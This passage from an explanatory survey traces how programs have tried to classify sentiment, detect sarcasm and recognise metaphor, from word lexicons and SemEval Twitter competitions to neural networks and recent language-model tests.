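One of them, Julian Brooke, had extracted the words with the strongest weights from a film review classifier that was 85.1% accurate. Many were predictable, such as "worst", "waste" and "wonderful". But "2", "video", "tv" and "series" were among the most negative, because sequels and films based on video games or television series tend to get poor reviews. "Writer", "director" and "plot" also counted against a film, while "flaws" counted in its favour. These weights help to classify film reviews but would be useless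 or harmful for classifying reviews of televisions.

SO-CAL generalised better to new text. On a new set of consumer reviews, it was 80% accurate overall, ranging from 74% for books to 90% for computers. It also correctly classified 72% of sentences from news and 75% from blogs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

News headlines were harder. SO-CAL classified 62% correctly, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common polarity. More than half of the headlines contained no word from its dictionaries, so it had no word scores to add up. It was about 80% accurate on the rest.

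Adding more words isn't a reliable solution. When Taboada and colleagues collected 228 missing opinion words from 50 film reviews and added them to an earlier version of the dictionaries, performance on those reviews dropped by 4%. They suspected that rare words more often describe what happens in a film than judge it, the same difficulty Turney had with *The Matrix*.

### Words that state no opinion

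People had rated all those headlines as positive or negative, including the ones without a listed opinion word. A list of opinion words can easily leave out nouns such as "cancer" and "promotion", which have clear connotations but don't express an opinion.

Feng, Bose and Choi (2011), in *Learning General Connotation of Words using Graph-based Algorithms*, collected words with positive or negative connotations without asking people to score them. They relied on selectional preference, the tendency of a word to combine with certain kinds of words. People usually "prevent" or "suffer" things they dislike and "congratulate" others on things they value. A verb can provide this evidence even if it expresses no sentiment itself. "Save", for example, wasn't listed as positive in the standard sentiment lexicon, but people save things they care about.

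Their program started from 20 verbs that usually take objects with positive connotations and 20 that usually take negative ones. It then used Google's counts of short word sequences on the web to find words that appeared shortly after each verb. This produced two networks, one positive and one negative, with verbs on one side, their likely objects on the other and a weighted link between each pair that occurred together.

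One of the algorithms that Feng and colleagues tried, HITS, was originally a method for ranking web pages. In outline, it repeats two calculations until the scores settle:

- score of an object = sum of (link weight × score of verb), over all the verbs linked to it;
- score of a verb = sum of (link weight × score of object), over all the objects linked to it.

Suppose "prevent" and "suffer" both start with a score of 1 in the negative network, and their links to "injury" have invented weights of 0.2 and 0.3. "Injury" then scores 0.5. A word that rarely follows either verb, such as "diploma", scores close to zero. In a second round, the program adds verbs from outside the original 40, and a verb that often takes objects like "injury" also scores high. A word that appears in both networks gets the polarity of the network where it scores higher.

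The program identified "endure" and "apologize" as verbs that take negative objects. It labelled words such as "diploma" and "housewarming" positive, and words such as "seasickness" and "gangrenous" negative. Less convincingly, it also labelled "bloodmobile", a vehicle for collecting blood donations, negative.

Feng and colleagues tested the connotation lexicon on 100,000 tweets, half with a smiling emoticon and half with a frowning one. A bag-of-words classifier was 69.9% accurate. Adding Wilson and colleagues' lexicon raised accuracy to only 70.3%, but adding 6,000 connotation words as well raised it to 76.8%.

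Human judges agreed with the program on 88% of a sample of words that appeared in only one of the networks. For words in both, agreement with the two best algorithms ranged from 40% to 63%. A baseline that counted how often words followed the original verbs matched the judges' ratings better than both algorithms in three of the four samples. The connotations were useful for sorting tweets, but the judges' ratings provide little evidence that the more elaborate algorithms were better than counting.

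Two years later Feng and Choi, with two other colleagues at Stony Brook University, built a much larger lexicon. They kept the verbs and added three other kinds of evidence. Words joined with "and" should tend to have similar connotations, as in Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown's work on adjectives. Synonyms should have the same polarity, and antonyms should have opposite polarities. An optimisation program then looked for the scores that best satisfied all these constraints. If *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the positive scores of two words, from 0 to 1, the program applied a penalty proportional to |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| when they were synonyms and to |*x*ᵢ − (1 − *x*ⱼ)| when they were antonyms.

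The resulting lexicon had about 70,000 positive and negative words, including 22,000 names. It listed "Hawaii" and "Einstein" as positive and "Enron" and "Katrina" as negative. Five people judged each of 4,000 words, and the lexicon matched the majority's verdict 77% of the time. A single judge matched the verdict of the other four only 66% of the time. The program averaged the habits of a huge number of writers, while each judge had one set of associations, so its higher score doesn't mean it understood the words better.

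The new lexicon also did better than older ones when a program simply added up positive and negative words. It classified 70.1% of emoticon tweets correctly, compared with 65.0% for two standard sentiment lexicons combined. On the most emotional headlines, it reached 93.5%, compared with 80.5%.

The lexicon still gave each word a single value for each part of speech, regardless of context. The Stony Brook researchers introduce their work with a sentence saying that geothermal energy helps to reduce greenhouse emissions. The sentence reports a fact, but it may improve a reader's opinion of geothermal energy. To predict that effect, a program needs both the negative connotation of "emissions", which the lexicon correctly records, and a way to work out that reducing something bad is good. A program that only adds up connotations would count "emissions" against geothermal energy.

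### Combining phrases up a tree

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem of combination in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. Earlier researchers had usually labelled whole reviews or sentences, so a program had to infer how the parts contributed. To build the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, Socher and colleagues used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to divide 11,855 sentences from film reviews into nested phrases. Three people then rated the sentiment of each of the 215,154 phrases, shown in random order, on a sliding scale.

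They trained a neural network on these labels. It represents each word as a vector, a list of about 30 numbers that it adjusts during training. To process "not very good", it first combines the vectors for "very" and "good" into a new vector of the same length, then combines that with the vector for "not". At every stage, a classifier uses the current vector to assign one of five grades, from very negative to very positive. Because each combined vector has the same length as a word's vector, the network can keep combining them until it has one vector for the whole sentence.

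If *b* and *c* are the vectors for two neighbouring words or phrases, and [*b*; *c*] is the list made by joining them end to end, the vector for the combined phrase is:

*p* = tanh( [*b*; *c*]ᵀ *V* [*b*; *c*] + *W* [*b*; *c*] )

The first term multiplies the numbers by one another and weights each product using *V*. The second term multiplies each number by a weight from *W* and adds the products. The function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Training adjusts *V*, *W* and the word vectors to bring the grades closer to the human labels throughout the tree.

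The multiplication lets one word change the value of another, so "not" can lower the score of "good" and raise the score of "bad". The classifiers of 2002 couldn't do this because they added up weights.

Socher and colleagues compared their network with older methods on the same data:

| Method | Positive or negative sentence | Five grades |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, single words | 79.4% | 40.7% |
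| Naive Bayes, single words | 81.8% | 41.0% |
| Naive Bayes, word pairs | 83.1% | 41.9% |
| Recursive network without the multiplied terms | 82.4% | 43.2% |
| Full network | 85.4% | 45.7% |

The paper reports a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85.4% over earlier work, but part of that came from the new labels, which also improved the older methods. The best program beat the word-pair method by 2.3 points, or about 42 of the 1,821 test sentences. When sorting sentences into five grades, it still misclassified more than half.

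Most sentences don't depend on negation, so an overall score is a poor measure of how well a system handles it. To test this, Socher and colleagues took 21 positive sentences and wrote a negated version of each. The full network recognised the change from positive to negative in 71.4% of cases, compared with only 19.0% for naive Bayes with word pairs. The network even recognised a reversal without "not", when "least compelling" replaced "most compelling".

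A program could pass that test by treating every negation as negative, so they also tested negated versions of negative sentences. "The movie was not terrible" should be less negative than "The movie was terrible", though it need not be positive. The network correctly rated the negated sentence as less negative 81.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model that used word pairs. Training on labelled phrases had taught it something close to the shift rule that Taboada and colleagues had written by hand.

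The network had more difficulty with sentences containing "but". One reviewer concedes that a film has "slow and repetitive parts", but finds "just enough spice to keep it interesting". To get full credit, a program had to classify both halves correctly and recognise that the second half kept its polarity when joined to "but". The network did this for 41% of 131 sentences, compared with 27% for a program using word pairs. The network also processed only one sentence at a time, so it could not connect the reversal in the Stallone review, which begins in a new sentence with "However", to the earlier praise.

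### A common test on Twitter

Most of these figures are hard to compare because they come from different texts and scoring rules. In 2013, a competition called SemEval gave 44 teams the same task. The organisers, Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues, collected tweets on popular topics and paid five people to label each one (*SemEval-2013 Task 2*). Teams could classify phrases the organisers had marked, whole messages, or both, as positive, negative or neutral. The score was the average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative categories.

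The best system scored 88.9 on marked phrases but only 69.0 on whole messages. Systems trained only on the organisers' data averaged 74.1 and 53.7. Calling every message positive would have scored 29.2.

Nakov and colleagues suggest that phrases are less ambiguous than messages. The mix of labels probably mattered too, since fewer than 4% of the marked phrases in the Twitter test were neutral, compared with 43% of the messages. Marking the phrases had already largely separated those expressing sentiment from neutral ones, which was the first of Wilson and colleagues' two steps and the one on which a word list failed worst.

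The competition was also easier than real monitoring of Twitter in one respect. The organisers discarded tweets that contained no strongly positive or negative words from an existing lexicon, to avoid having too many neutral messages. This removed many tweets in which people convey an opinion through facts alone.

Some tweets don't have one correct polarity. In an example the organisers gave annotators, a customer says that when AT&T does something nice it feels like a favour, whereas T-Mobile treats it as normal. The message criticises AT&T and praises T-Mobile. Under the competition's rules, the label had to reflect the stronger sentiment, but each company would want to know what the customer thought of it. Mixed sentiment also occurs outside Twitter. In Wilson and colleagues' documents, 17% of the sentences with at least two expressions of opinion or feeling contained both positive and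 negative ones.

Researchers had made some progress on identifying the targets of opinions. Wilson and colleagues describe earlier programs that used handwritten patterns to find opinions about specific items, with high precision but very low recall. Other programs rated separate aspects of a restaurant, such as its food and its atmosphere. These methods required someone to decide in advance which targets mattered.

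Later competitions reused the 2013 tweets, so they give a rough measure of progress. Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues report in *SemEval-2014 Task 9* that the best score on whole messages rose to 72.1. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* reports a best score of 72.3 two years later. *Sentiment Analysis in SemEval*, a 2025 review of these competitions, lists informal language and messages with opposing sentiments among the main difficulties in 2013. The organisers added a set of sarcastic tweets in 2014, and most systems did worse on them.

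### The state of the field in 2013, and what has changed

By 2013 sentiment analysis was good enough to be useful when a company had thousands of reviews of one kind of product and wanted to know how many were favourable. Individual errors matter less in a total, provided they don't all lean the same way. The programs were much less reliable on a single tweet. They could often handle a nearby "not" or "very", and large lexicons helped them identify things people generally like or dislike. They had no general way to tell whether a sentence expressed an opinion, whom or what the opinion was about, or how one sentence altered the meaning of another. None could use a fact about the situation that was missing from the text, such as the weather outside the truck driver's cab.

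Language models avoid several restrictions built into these programs. They don't need a separate parser or a dictionary with one score per word. They can take in a whole review, so a "However" in one sentence can affect how they interpret the sentence before it. A user can also ask specifically what the customer thinks of T-Mobile.

Their accuracy is a separate question, and a high score on the 2013 tweets would not settle it. The organisers published the labelled data, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. The labels are also uncertain, since the average annotator chose the majority's label for a whole test tweet only about 77% of the time. Some of the errors counted in scoring therefore reflect disagreement among people about what a tweet means.

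## Can a program recognise sarcasm?

A program can count the opinion words in a sarcastic message correctly and still misclassify it. Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013), in *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*, quote a tweet that begins "yay! it's a holiday weekend and i'm on call for work!" and adds "couldn't be more thrilled!" A polarity counter finds "yay" and "thrilled" and classifies the complaint as positive. A negation rule would not really help, because it would treat "thrilled" as negated by "couldn't" even if the writer were sincere.

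A program can't interpret all sarcasm by detecting it and reversing the polarity, because some sarcastic remarks don't say the opposite of what the writer thinks. Davidov, Tsur and Rappoport (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Recognition of Sarcastic Sentences in Twitter and Amazon*, give the example of a music player that a reviewer calls "Defective by design". The remark mocks a product famous for its design, but the words are already negative, so reversing them would turn the insult into praise. Another reviewer titles a book review "Love The Cover". That may be true, and the reader has to remember the proverb about judging books by their covers to see the insult.

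### Patterns from Amazon and Twitter

Davidov and colleagues used a semi-supervised method, which learns from a few labelled examples and automatically finds more. They started with 80 sarcastic and 505 ordinary sentences from Amazon reviews, each rated from 1 (clearly not sarcastic) to 5 (clearly sarcastic). They assumed that sarcastic sentences tend to occur together, so their program searched the web for each sentence and gave the sentences around it the same rating. This produced 471 sarcastic examples and 5,020 ordinary ones.

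The program then looked for patterns of common words. It kept frequent words and punctuation marks, replaced rarer words with empty slots, and replaced names with general labels such as COMPANY. For example, the review sentence "Garmin apparently does not care much about product quality or customer support" produced patterns including "COMPANY (slot) does not (slot) much" and "not (slot) much". The program discarded patterns that occurred in reviews of only one product, and those that occurred in both clearly sarcastic and clearly ordinary examples.

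Long patterns rarely match a new sentence exactly, so the program also gave credit for partial matches:

- 1 if every part of the pattern appears in order with nothing in between;
- 0.1 if every part appears in order but with extra words in between;
- 0.1 × *n*/*N* if only *n* of the pattern's *N* parts appear, where *n* is at least two;
- 0 otherwise.

For the Garmin sentence, "COMPANY (slot) does not" scores 1. "COMPANY (slot) not" scores 0.1, because the sentence has "does" between the slot word and "not". "COMPANY (slot) (slot) does not" scores 0.08, because the sentence has only one word for the two slots, so four of the pattern's five parts match.

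The program combined these scores with a few other features, such as the number of exclamation marks, into a list of numbers for each sentence. To rate a new sentence, it found the five labelled sentences with the most similar lists and took a weighted average of their ratings. It classed a sentence rated 3 or more as sarcastic. If no labelled sentence shared a pattern with the new one, it classed the new one as sincere.

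Davidov and colleagues ran the program on 66,000 Amazon reviews and 5.9 million tweets. From each source they drew 90 sentences that it had flagged as sarcastic and 90 that it had not, and had three people rate each one. On Amazon, precision was 76.6%, recall 81.3% and the F1 score 78.8%. *ICWSM — A Great Catchy Name* (Tsur, Davidov and Rappoport, 2010) reported similar results for an earlier test on the same reviews. A simpler program, which flagged strongly positive words in reviews with low star ratings, reached an F1 score of only 24.2%. Its recall was 16%, so most of the sarcastic sentences did not combine strongly positive words with a low rating.

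The F1 score was higher on Twitter, at 82.7%, even though the sarcastic training examples came from Amazon. Davidov and colleagues suggest that people make sarcasm more obvious in tweets because a tweet has to stand alone. A sentence in a review can depend on the sentences around it, which the raters did not see.

The recall figures are too high for Twitter as a whole. The program had flagged half the test tweets, but it would flag a much smaller share of ordinary tweets. The scores imply that about one in eight unflagged tweets was also sarcastic. If the program flagged 5% of all tweets (an invented figure), it would find only about a quarter of the sarcastic ones. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that recall is hard to estimate on such large unlabelled collections.

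### Asking the author

Some writers mark their own sarcasm with the hashtag #sarcasm. Researchers can use these hashtags as labels instead of having annotators guess what the writer meant. But when Davidov and colleagues tested their program against 1,500 tagged tweets, recall fell to 43.6% and the F1 score to 54.5%.

They found three uses of the tag. Some people added it so that others could find the tweet in a search. Others used it to explain that an earlier tweet had been sarcastic, so the tagged tweet itself wasn't. A third group added it because nobody could have detected the sarcasm otherwise, as in "can't wait to get home tonite". Tagged tweets therefore include some that aren't sarcastic and an unusually large number of difficult cases.

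González-Ibáñez, Muresan and Wacholder (2011), in *Identifying Sarcasm in Twitter*, tried to clean up these labels. They kept only tweets with the tag at the very end, then checked by hand that it was not part of the message, which removed remarks such as "I really love #sarcasm". They collected 900 sarcastic tweets this way, along with 900 positive and 900 negative ones that had tags such as #happy and #angry. They trained standard classifiers on single words, or on word categories, emoticons and whether the tweet was a reply. Then they asked people to classify a sample of the same tweets:

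| Task | Tweets | Guessing | Best classifier | Average human judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, positive or negative | 270 | 33% | 57.4% | 62.6% |
| Sarcastic or not | 180 | 50% | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Sarcastic or not, all with emoticons | 100 | 50% | 71.0% | 73.0% |

The classifier's lead in the second row is about three tweets. This doesn't show that the program performed well, because the human judges did badly too. Even when all three judges in that test agreed, they contradicted the author's own label on 17% of the tweets.

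The judges complained that the messages were short and lacked context, and one said that it was sometimes necessary to know about recent events. One author, for example, praised Miami for its "attention to detail in preserving historic landmarks". A reader who doesn't know what has happened to those landmarks cannot tell whether this is a compliment, though the author's friends might know at once. People are therefore probably better at recognising sarcasm in ordinary life than these scores suggest, and a program that reads only the tweet has the same disadvantage as the judges. Later classifiers became more accurate when researchers added information about a tweet's author, its audience or the exchange it belonged to.

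Researchers can instead ask readers to judge whether a tweet is sarcastic. Riloff and colleagues hid the hashtags and told their annotators to mark a tweet as sarcastic only if the text alone showed it. Each pair of annotators scored at least 0.80 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Davidov and colleagues' raters, who had no such rule for unclear cases, had scored 0.34 on Amazon sentences and 0.41 on tweets, on a similar scale. But Riloff and colleagues' annotators accepted only 45% of 1,600 tweets whose authors had tagged them as sarcastic. One tweet they might reasonably have rejected was "The most boring hockey game ever". Author labels and reader labels measure different things, so a classifier's score on one is a poor guide to its performance on the other.

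### "Love being ignored"

Riloff and colleagues concentrated on one common form of sarcasm, in which someone expresses pleasure at something unpleasant, as in "Oh how I love being ignored". A program can find "love" in a sentiment lexicon, but "being ignored" expresses no opinion. People recognise it as unpleasant because they know what it is like.

Their program learned such situations from 35,000 tweets with a sarcasm hashtag and 140,000 without one. It began with the single word "love" and collected the phrases of up to three words that came straight after it in the sarcastic tweets. From "I love waiting forever for the doctor" it took "waiting", "waiting forever" and "waiting forever for", then dropped the last because it did not fit any of the permitted grammatical patterns. It scored each remaining phrase by this fraction:

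score = sarcastic tweets where the phrase follows a positive expression ÷ all tweets where it does

If "being ignored" follows "love" in 20 tweets and 18 of them are sarcastic, its score is 0.9. The program accepted up to 20 phrases at a time with scores of at least 0.8. It then used the negative situations it had found to find more positive expressions nearby, and used those to find more situations. It stopped when no new phrase scored highly enough. By then it had 239 negative situations, such as "getting up early" and "not sleeping", and 46 positive expressions.

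The idea resembles the connotation lexicon of Feng and colleagues, which treated the objects of "suffer" and "prevent" as unpleasant. In sarcastic tweets, "love" can also be a sign that its object is unpleasant.

The test set had 3,000 tweets, of which the annotators considered 23% sarcastic:

| Program calls a tweet sarcastic if it finds | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive word from a standard lexicon | 34% | 77% | 47% |
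| A positive word shortly before a negative word from that lexicon | 40% | 9% | 14% |
| A learned positive verb shortly before a learned negative situation | 70% | 9% | 15% |
| The same, or a phrase such as "so much fun" near a negative situation | 63% | 13% | 22% |
| Sarcasm according to a support vector machine using words and word pairs | 64% | 39% | 48% |
| Sarcasm according to either of the previous two methods | 62% | 44% | 51% |

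The second and third rows support the theory behind the method. Praise followed by a negative word is weak evidence of sarcasm, perhaps because the two often describe different things. Praise followed by an unpleasant situation is much stronger evidence. The learned phrases also found tweets that the support vector machine had missed, such as "i love fighting with the one i love". But even the combined method missed more than half of the sarcastic tweets.

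Some of those misses result from the program's design. It looked for a positive expression within a few words of a situation on its list, so it would miss someone who mentions a root canal in one sentence and says "Yay, I can't wait" in the next. It also did not look for sarcasm that sounds negative but is meant kindly, such as "That must suck" in reply to a friend's good news. And it could not detect the sarcasm in "Wow GPRS data speeds are blazing fast", one of Davidov and colleagues' examples, because the unpleasant situation is the slow connection, which the tweet never mentions.

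The program also mistook sincere statements for sarcasm. It had learned "working" as a negative situation, so it classified "I love working there" as sarcastic. Learning longer phrases might correct that mistake, but it would not help with "waking up early", which some people sincerely enjoy.

### Scoring the sentiment of figurative tweets

A company that monitors opinion may not care whether a tweet is sarcastic, as long as the program gets its sentiment right. In the 2015 SemEval competition, 15 teams used programs to score the sentiment of 4,000 tweets from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive) (Ghosh, Li and colleagues, 2015, *SemEval-2015 Task 11*). The organisers had chosen most of the tweets because they were likely to contain sarcasm, irony or metaphor. The correct score for each tweet was a weighted average of several people's scores for what the author meant.

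The main measure was cosine similarity. If *p*ᵢ is the program's score for tweet *i* and *g*ᵢ is the human score, it is:

cosine = Σ*p*ᵢ*g*ᵢ ÷ ( √Σ*p*ᵢ² × √Σ*g*ᵢ² )

The result is 1 when the two lists of scores are identical or proportional. A second measure, mean squared error, averages (*p*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)², so lower is better. A team from Concordia University came first on both, with these results:

| Type of tweet | Cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
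|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.892 | 1.023 |
| Irony | 0.904 | 0.779 |
| Metaphor | 0.655 | 3.155 |
| Other | 0.584 | 3.411 |
| All | 0.758 | 2.117 |

The scores don't show that programs could recognise sarcasm or irony, although these appear to be the easiest categories. The organisers had found many of the tweets by searching for hashtags such as #sarcasm and #not, and they left the hashtags in the text. *ValenTo* (Hernández Farías, Sulis and colleagues, 2015) describes an entry with a feature designed to reverse a tweet's polarity if the tweet contained either of those two tags.

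The sarcastic tweets were also negative on average, at about −2. Imagine three tweets whose correct scores are −1, −2 and −3. A program that answers −2 every time gets a cosine of 0.93 without distinguishing between them. The training data encouraged such answers. Karanasou, Doulkeridis and Halkidi (2015), in *DsUniPi*, counted 85.2% of the tweets they retrieved as negative. The entry by Hernández Farías and colleagues scored 0.895 on sarcasm but only 0.202 on the "other" tweets, which the organisers had drawn from general Twitter traffic. One entry from Copenhagen had the highest score of all on those general tweets, at 0.612, but scored −0.148 on sarcasm.

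### Language models on the same problem

Language models can use far more knowledge than a list of 239 unpleasant situations, and the better ones make few mistakes on clear examples. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested how well 59 models could sort 1,000 short posts about academic research into praise, criticism, sarcasm, questions and procedural remarks. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels on about 97–99% of posts. Small models that can run on a user's own computer did much worse, and one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, matched only 4% of the labels on a set of difficult sarcastic posts.

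However, these posts were unusually clear. Two language models wrote them, and Haman kept a post only if three leading models independently gave it the same label. This removed the kind of ambiguous post that González-Ibáñez and colleagues' judges found difficult. It also means the test measures agreement with other models, although Haman checked the final labels personally.

Scores are much lower on posts that people wrote. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) used two collections of comments from political forums and one of tweets. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 73.1% accuracy when simply asked whether each text was sarcastic. BERT, an older kind of neural network, averaged 71.8% after training on labelled examples. The difference between 73% and 97–99% is probably due at least as much to the choice of posts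 and labels as to the models. *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in July, still counts sarcasm among the kinds of complex meaning that give models significant difficulty.

Asking a model to reason in prescribed steps has not helped much. Inoshita and Mizuno tried three prompts that told GPT-4.1-mini to look for contradictions or to gather and connect cues. Two raised the score on one of the forum collections by less than a point, but all three lowered the average, to between 70.2% and 72.2%. *Commander-GPT* (2025) reports that elaborate step-by-step prompts were also of limited use for sarcasm that combines text and pictures. Models trained to work out their own reasoning steps might do better, but these comparisons don't test that.

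Inoshita and Mizuno improved accuracy by dividing the problem into separate questions. One copy of the model rates how positive a sentence's literal wording is, from −1 to 1. Another invents a plausible situation in which someone might say the sentence, and a third rates how people would normally feel about that situation. The program subtracts the third copy's rating from the first's. For "I love being ignored", the ratings might be 0.9 and −0.8, a gap of 1.7. This is the same contrast that Riloff and colleagues used, but it relies on the model's general knowledge instead of a list of phrases. A fourth copy estimates whether the speaker intends sarcasm, and a simple classifier combines the results. Average accuracy rose to 75.0%, but some of the gain may have come from training the classifier on labelled examples, which the plain prompt did not use.

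The situation in that method is a guess, and a wrong guess can mislead the program. In one test, real context also made the results worse. *MuSaG* (2025), a German collection of sarcastic and sincere statements with text, sound and video, gave several models more of what surrounded each statement, and their performance fell to chance. The researchers suspect that the models failed to identify which statement to judge, even though the instructions specified it. In one case, three of the four models misclassified a sincere sentence that followed a sarcastic-sounding one. Context did help in some other examples, so it could be informative when a model connected it to the right words.

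## Can a program recognise and interpret metaphor?

People often use metaphor in plain statements of fact, such as "Inflation has eaten up all my savings." Shutova, Sun and Korhonen (2010), in *Metaphor Identification Using Verb and Noun Clustering*, cite a count that found a metaphor in 241 of 761 sentences of British English. A program that handled only literal language would have trouble with nearly a third of these sentences.

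Researchers divide the problem into two tasks, recognition and interpretation. To recognise the metaphor in "How can I kill a process?", a program has to detect that "kill" isn't literal. To interpret it, the program has to identify that the speaker wants to force a piece of software to stop. A program might be able to recognise a metaphor without being able to interpret it.

In 1980 the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that many metaphors belong to systematic mappings between two areas of experience. The source domain supplies the vocabulary, and the target domain is the subject. In "He shot down all of my arguments", the source domain is war and the target domain is argument. The same mapping lets people speak of attacking a claim or defending a position, so a program given the mapping could interpret many expressions. But Lakoff and Johnson did not explain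 how a reader or a program recognises a metaphor.

### "The car drank gasoline"

In the 1970s the computer scientist Yorick Wilks proposed a test for metaphor based on selectional preference, which Feng and colleagues later used to find connotations. The verb "drink" usually takes an animal as its subject and a liquid as its object. "My car drinks gasoline" violates the preference for an animal, which suggests that the sentence isn't literal. To interpret it, Wilks proposed searching a store of facts about cars for the closest match. Here the match is that a car's engine uses a liquid, so the program replaces "drink" with "use".

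Fass (1991), in *met\**, developed this idea into a working program. Its dictionary placed each word sense in a hierarchy and listed some facts about it. For "The car drank gasoline", the program takes these steps:

1. It checks whether a car is a kind of animal. The dictionary lists it as a kind of motor vehicle, so the sentence violates the verb's preference.
2. It tries five rules for metonymy, in which a speaker names one thing to refer to another connected with it. A waiter who says "The ham sandwich is waiting for his check" means the customer who ordered it. None of the rules connects a car with an animal in this way.
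3. It looks up what the dictionary says about animals and drinking, and finds that animals drink drinks.
4. It compares that fact with 11 facts about cars, including that they have engines and carry passengers. "Cars use gasoline" matches, because the dictionary lists drinking and using as two ways of expending something, and drinks and gasoline as two kinds of liquid.

The program therefore classifies the sentence as a metaphor. Without such an analogy, it would have classified the sentence as anomalous, as it does with "The idea drank the heart". The same procedure works for "The ship ploughed the waves", where the program matches a plough moving through soil with a ship sailing through water.

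The matching fact also provides a simple interpretation, but only because someone entered it in the right form. The dictionary covered just over 500 word senses, and Fass demonstrated the program on short example sentences.

A very similar sentence, "The car drank coffee", could cause trouble. The program finds a metaphor between "car" and "drank" and a literal relation between "drank" and "coffee", but neither result shows that the whole sentence is odd. Fass suggested adding a step that compares the two facts behind these results, that cars use gasoline and that people drink coffee, and treats the sentence as anomalous if they are too different.

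### When the preference test fails

Some metaphors violate no preference. "The rock is becoming brittle with age" is literal if a geologist says it about a stone, but a metaphor if a student says it about an elderly professor. "No man is an island" is a metaphor even though it is literally true. Fass also discusses an example from Johnson, "All men are animals". A biology lecturer can mean this literally, while a student who says it to her roommate after a bad date probably doesn't. A program that checks only whether the words fit together can't distinguish the two uses, because the words are the same. It also needs information about the situation in which they are said.

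The test also produces false alarms, because metonymy violates preferences too. In "Ted played Bach", the verb's preferred object is music, but Bach was a man. Fass's program has a rule that lets an artist stand for the artist's work. It replaces "Bach" with a musical piece, then uses another rule to replace the piece with the music it contains, which gives a literal reading. Shutova and colleagues point out that a violated preference can indicate any kind of non-literal or anomalous language, and that Fass's method of distinguishing these kinds relied mainly on hand-coded knowledge.

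### Comparing what people pour

Later researchers avoided some of this manual work by having programs learn preferences from large amounts of text. Mason's *CorMet* (2004) used the fact that a verb's preferences can differ between fields. In laboratory writing people usually pour liquids, but in financial writing they often pour money.

A user gave CorMet a few keywords for each of two domains, such as "beaker" and "molarity" for the laboratory and "stocks" and "arbitrage" for finance. The program used Google to collect web pages about each domain, identified the verbs typical of each, and recorded their subjects and objects. It grouped these nouns into classes using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

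The program then calculated how selective each verb was. For the objects of a verb *v*, the formula is:

S(*v*) = Σ P(*c* | *v*) × log [ P(*c* | *v*) ÷ P(*c*) ]

Here P(*c*) is the share of all nouns that belong to class *c*, P(*c* | *v*) is that class's share of the verb's objects, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose, with invented figures, that liquids make up 10% of all nouns but 80% of the objects of "pour". With two classes, liquids and everything else, and logarithms to base 2, "pour" scores 0.8 × log₂ 8 + 0.2 × log₂ (0.2 ÷ 0.9), or about 2.0. If liquids made up 10% of the objects of "remember", the same as their share of all nouns, that verb would score 0.

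A difference in preferences does not always indicate a metaphor. Chemists may sit down in laboratory documents and bankers in financial ones, but the writers aren't describing bankers as chemists. Mason therefore checked whether verbs typical of one domain were also used in the other. "Pour", "flow" and "freeze" go with liquids in the laboratory and with money in finance. "Spend", "invest" and "tax" go with money in finance but have no particular preference in the laboratory. This imbalance suggests that people talk about money as a liquid, but not about liquids as money.

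CorMet gave the mapping from liquids to income a confidence score of 0.56. It also found a mapping from liquids to information, with a score of 0.54, which makes sense because people say that information flows. But it gave 0.55 to a mistaken mapping from liquids to institutions, so the scores were little help in identifying the mistake. The program had treated the company in "The company dissolved" as playing the same role as the acid in "The acid dissolved the compound".

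Mason tested CorMet on 13 mappings from a list of common English metaphors that Lakoff and two colleagues had compiled. He judged that it found reasonable versions of 10 of them, or 77%, but warned against taking the figure too seriously because the test was small and the judgement subjective. One of the ten ran from feelings to military units, the reverse of "love is war". The program found nothing for "theories are fortifications", partly because its web pages on architecture were often about zoning and its pages on theory included calls for conference papers. It also found no mapping in any of six arbitrarily chosen pairs of domains, which suggests it did not find metaphors everywhere.

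The test covered only concrete domains, which make up about a fifth of the list. CorMet also searched for general mappings and was not designed to recognise or interpret a metaphor in a particular sentence. Other researchers later used mappings between domains to look for double meanings.

### From "stir excitement" to "swallow anger"

Shutova and colleagues wanted to find metaphorical phrases in ordinary text. They started with 62 phrases that people had marked as metaphors, each made up of a verb and its subject or object, such as "stir excitement", "cast doubt" and "throw remark".

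Their program clustered nouns and verbs by the grammatical contexts in which they occur. Concrete nouns such as "tea" and "beer" tend to cluster because their meanings are similar, but abstract nouns can cluster because people use the same metaphors for them. "Marriage", "democracy" and "regime" ended up in the same cluster, perhaps because people describe all three as mechanisms that work, break down or need mending.

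Given "stir excitement", the program could look for other nouns in the same cluster as "excitement" and other verbs in the same cluster as "stir". The verb cluster included "pour", "boil" and "swallow", which all relate to liquids. The program then searched the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, for combinations of these nouns and verbs. It found "swallow anger", even though "swallow" is not a synonym of "stir". It discarded verbs that scored below about 1.32 on the measure of selectivity that Mason used, because verbs such as "remember" and "choose" can be used with almost any noun.

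Five native English speakers with little or no training in linguistics judged a sample of the results. They counted a verb as metaphorical if it had a more basic meaning elsewhere, such as a more concrete or physical one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.63. The program's precision was 79%, which does not measure how many metaphors it missed. A simpler program that expanded the original phrases with synonyms from WordNet covered only 13% as many word meanings.

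In *Automatic Metaphor Interpretation as a Paraphrasing Task*, Shutova (2010) had a program interpret metaphorical verbs by replacing them with literal ones. *Comments week 2* (2011), a summary written for a university seminar, describes the procedure. The program ranks possible replacements by how likely they are in the context. It then uses WordNet to keep only verbs that are more general than the original or share a more general term with it. Finally, it uses selectional preferences to remove replacements that are themselves metaphorical and to rerank the rest.

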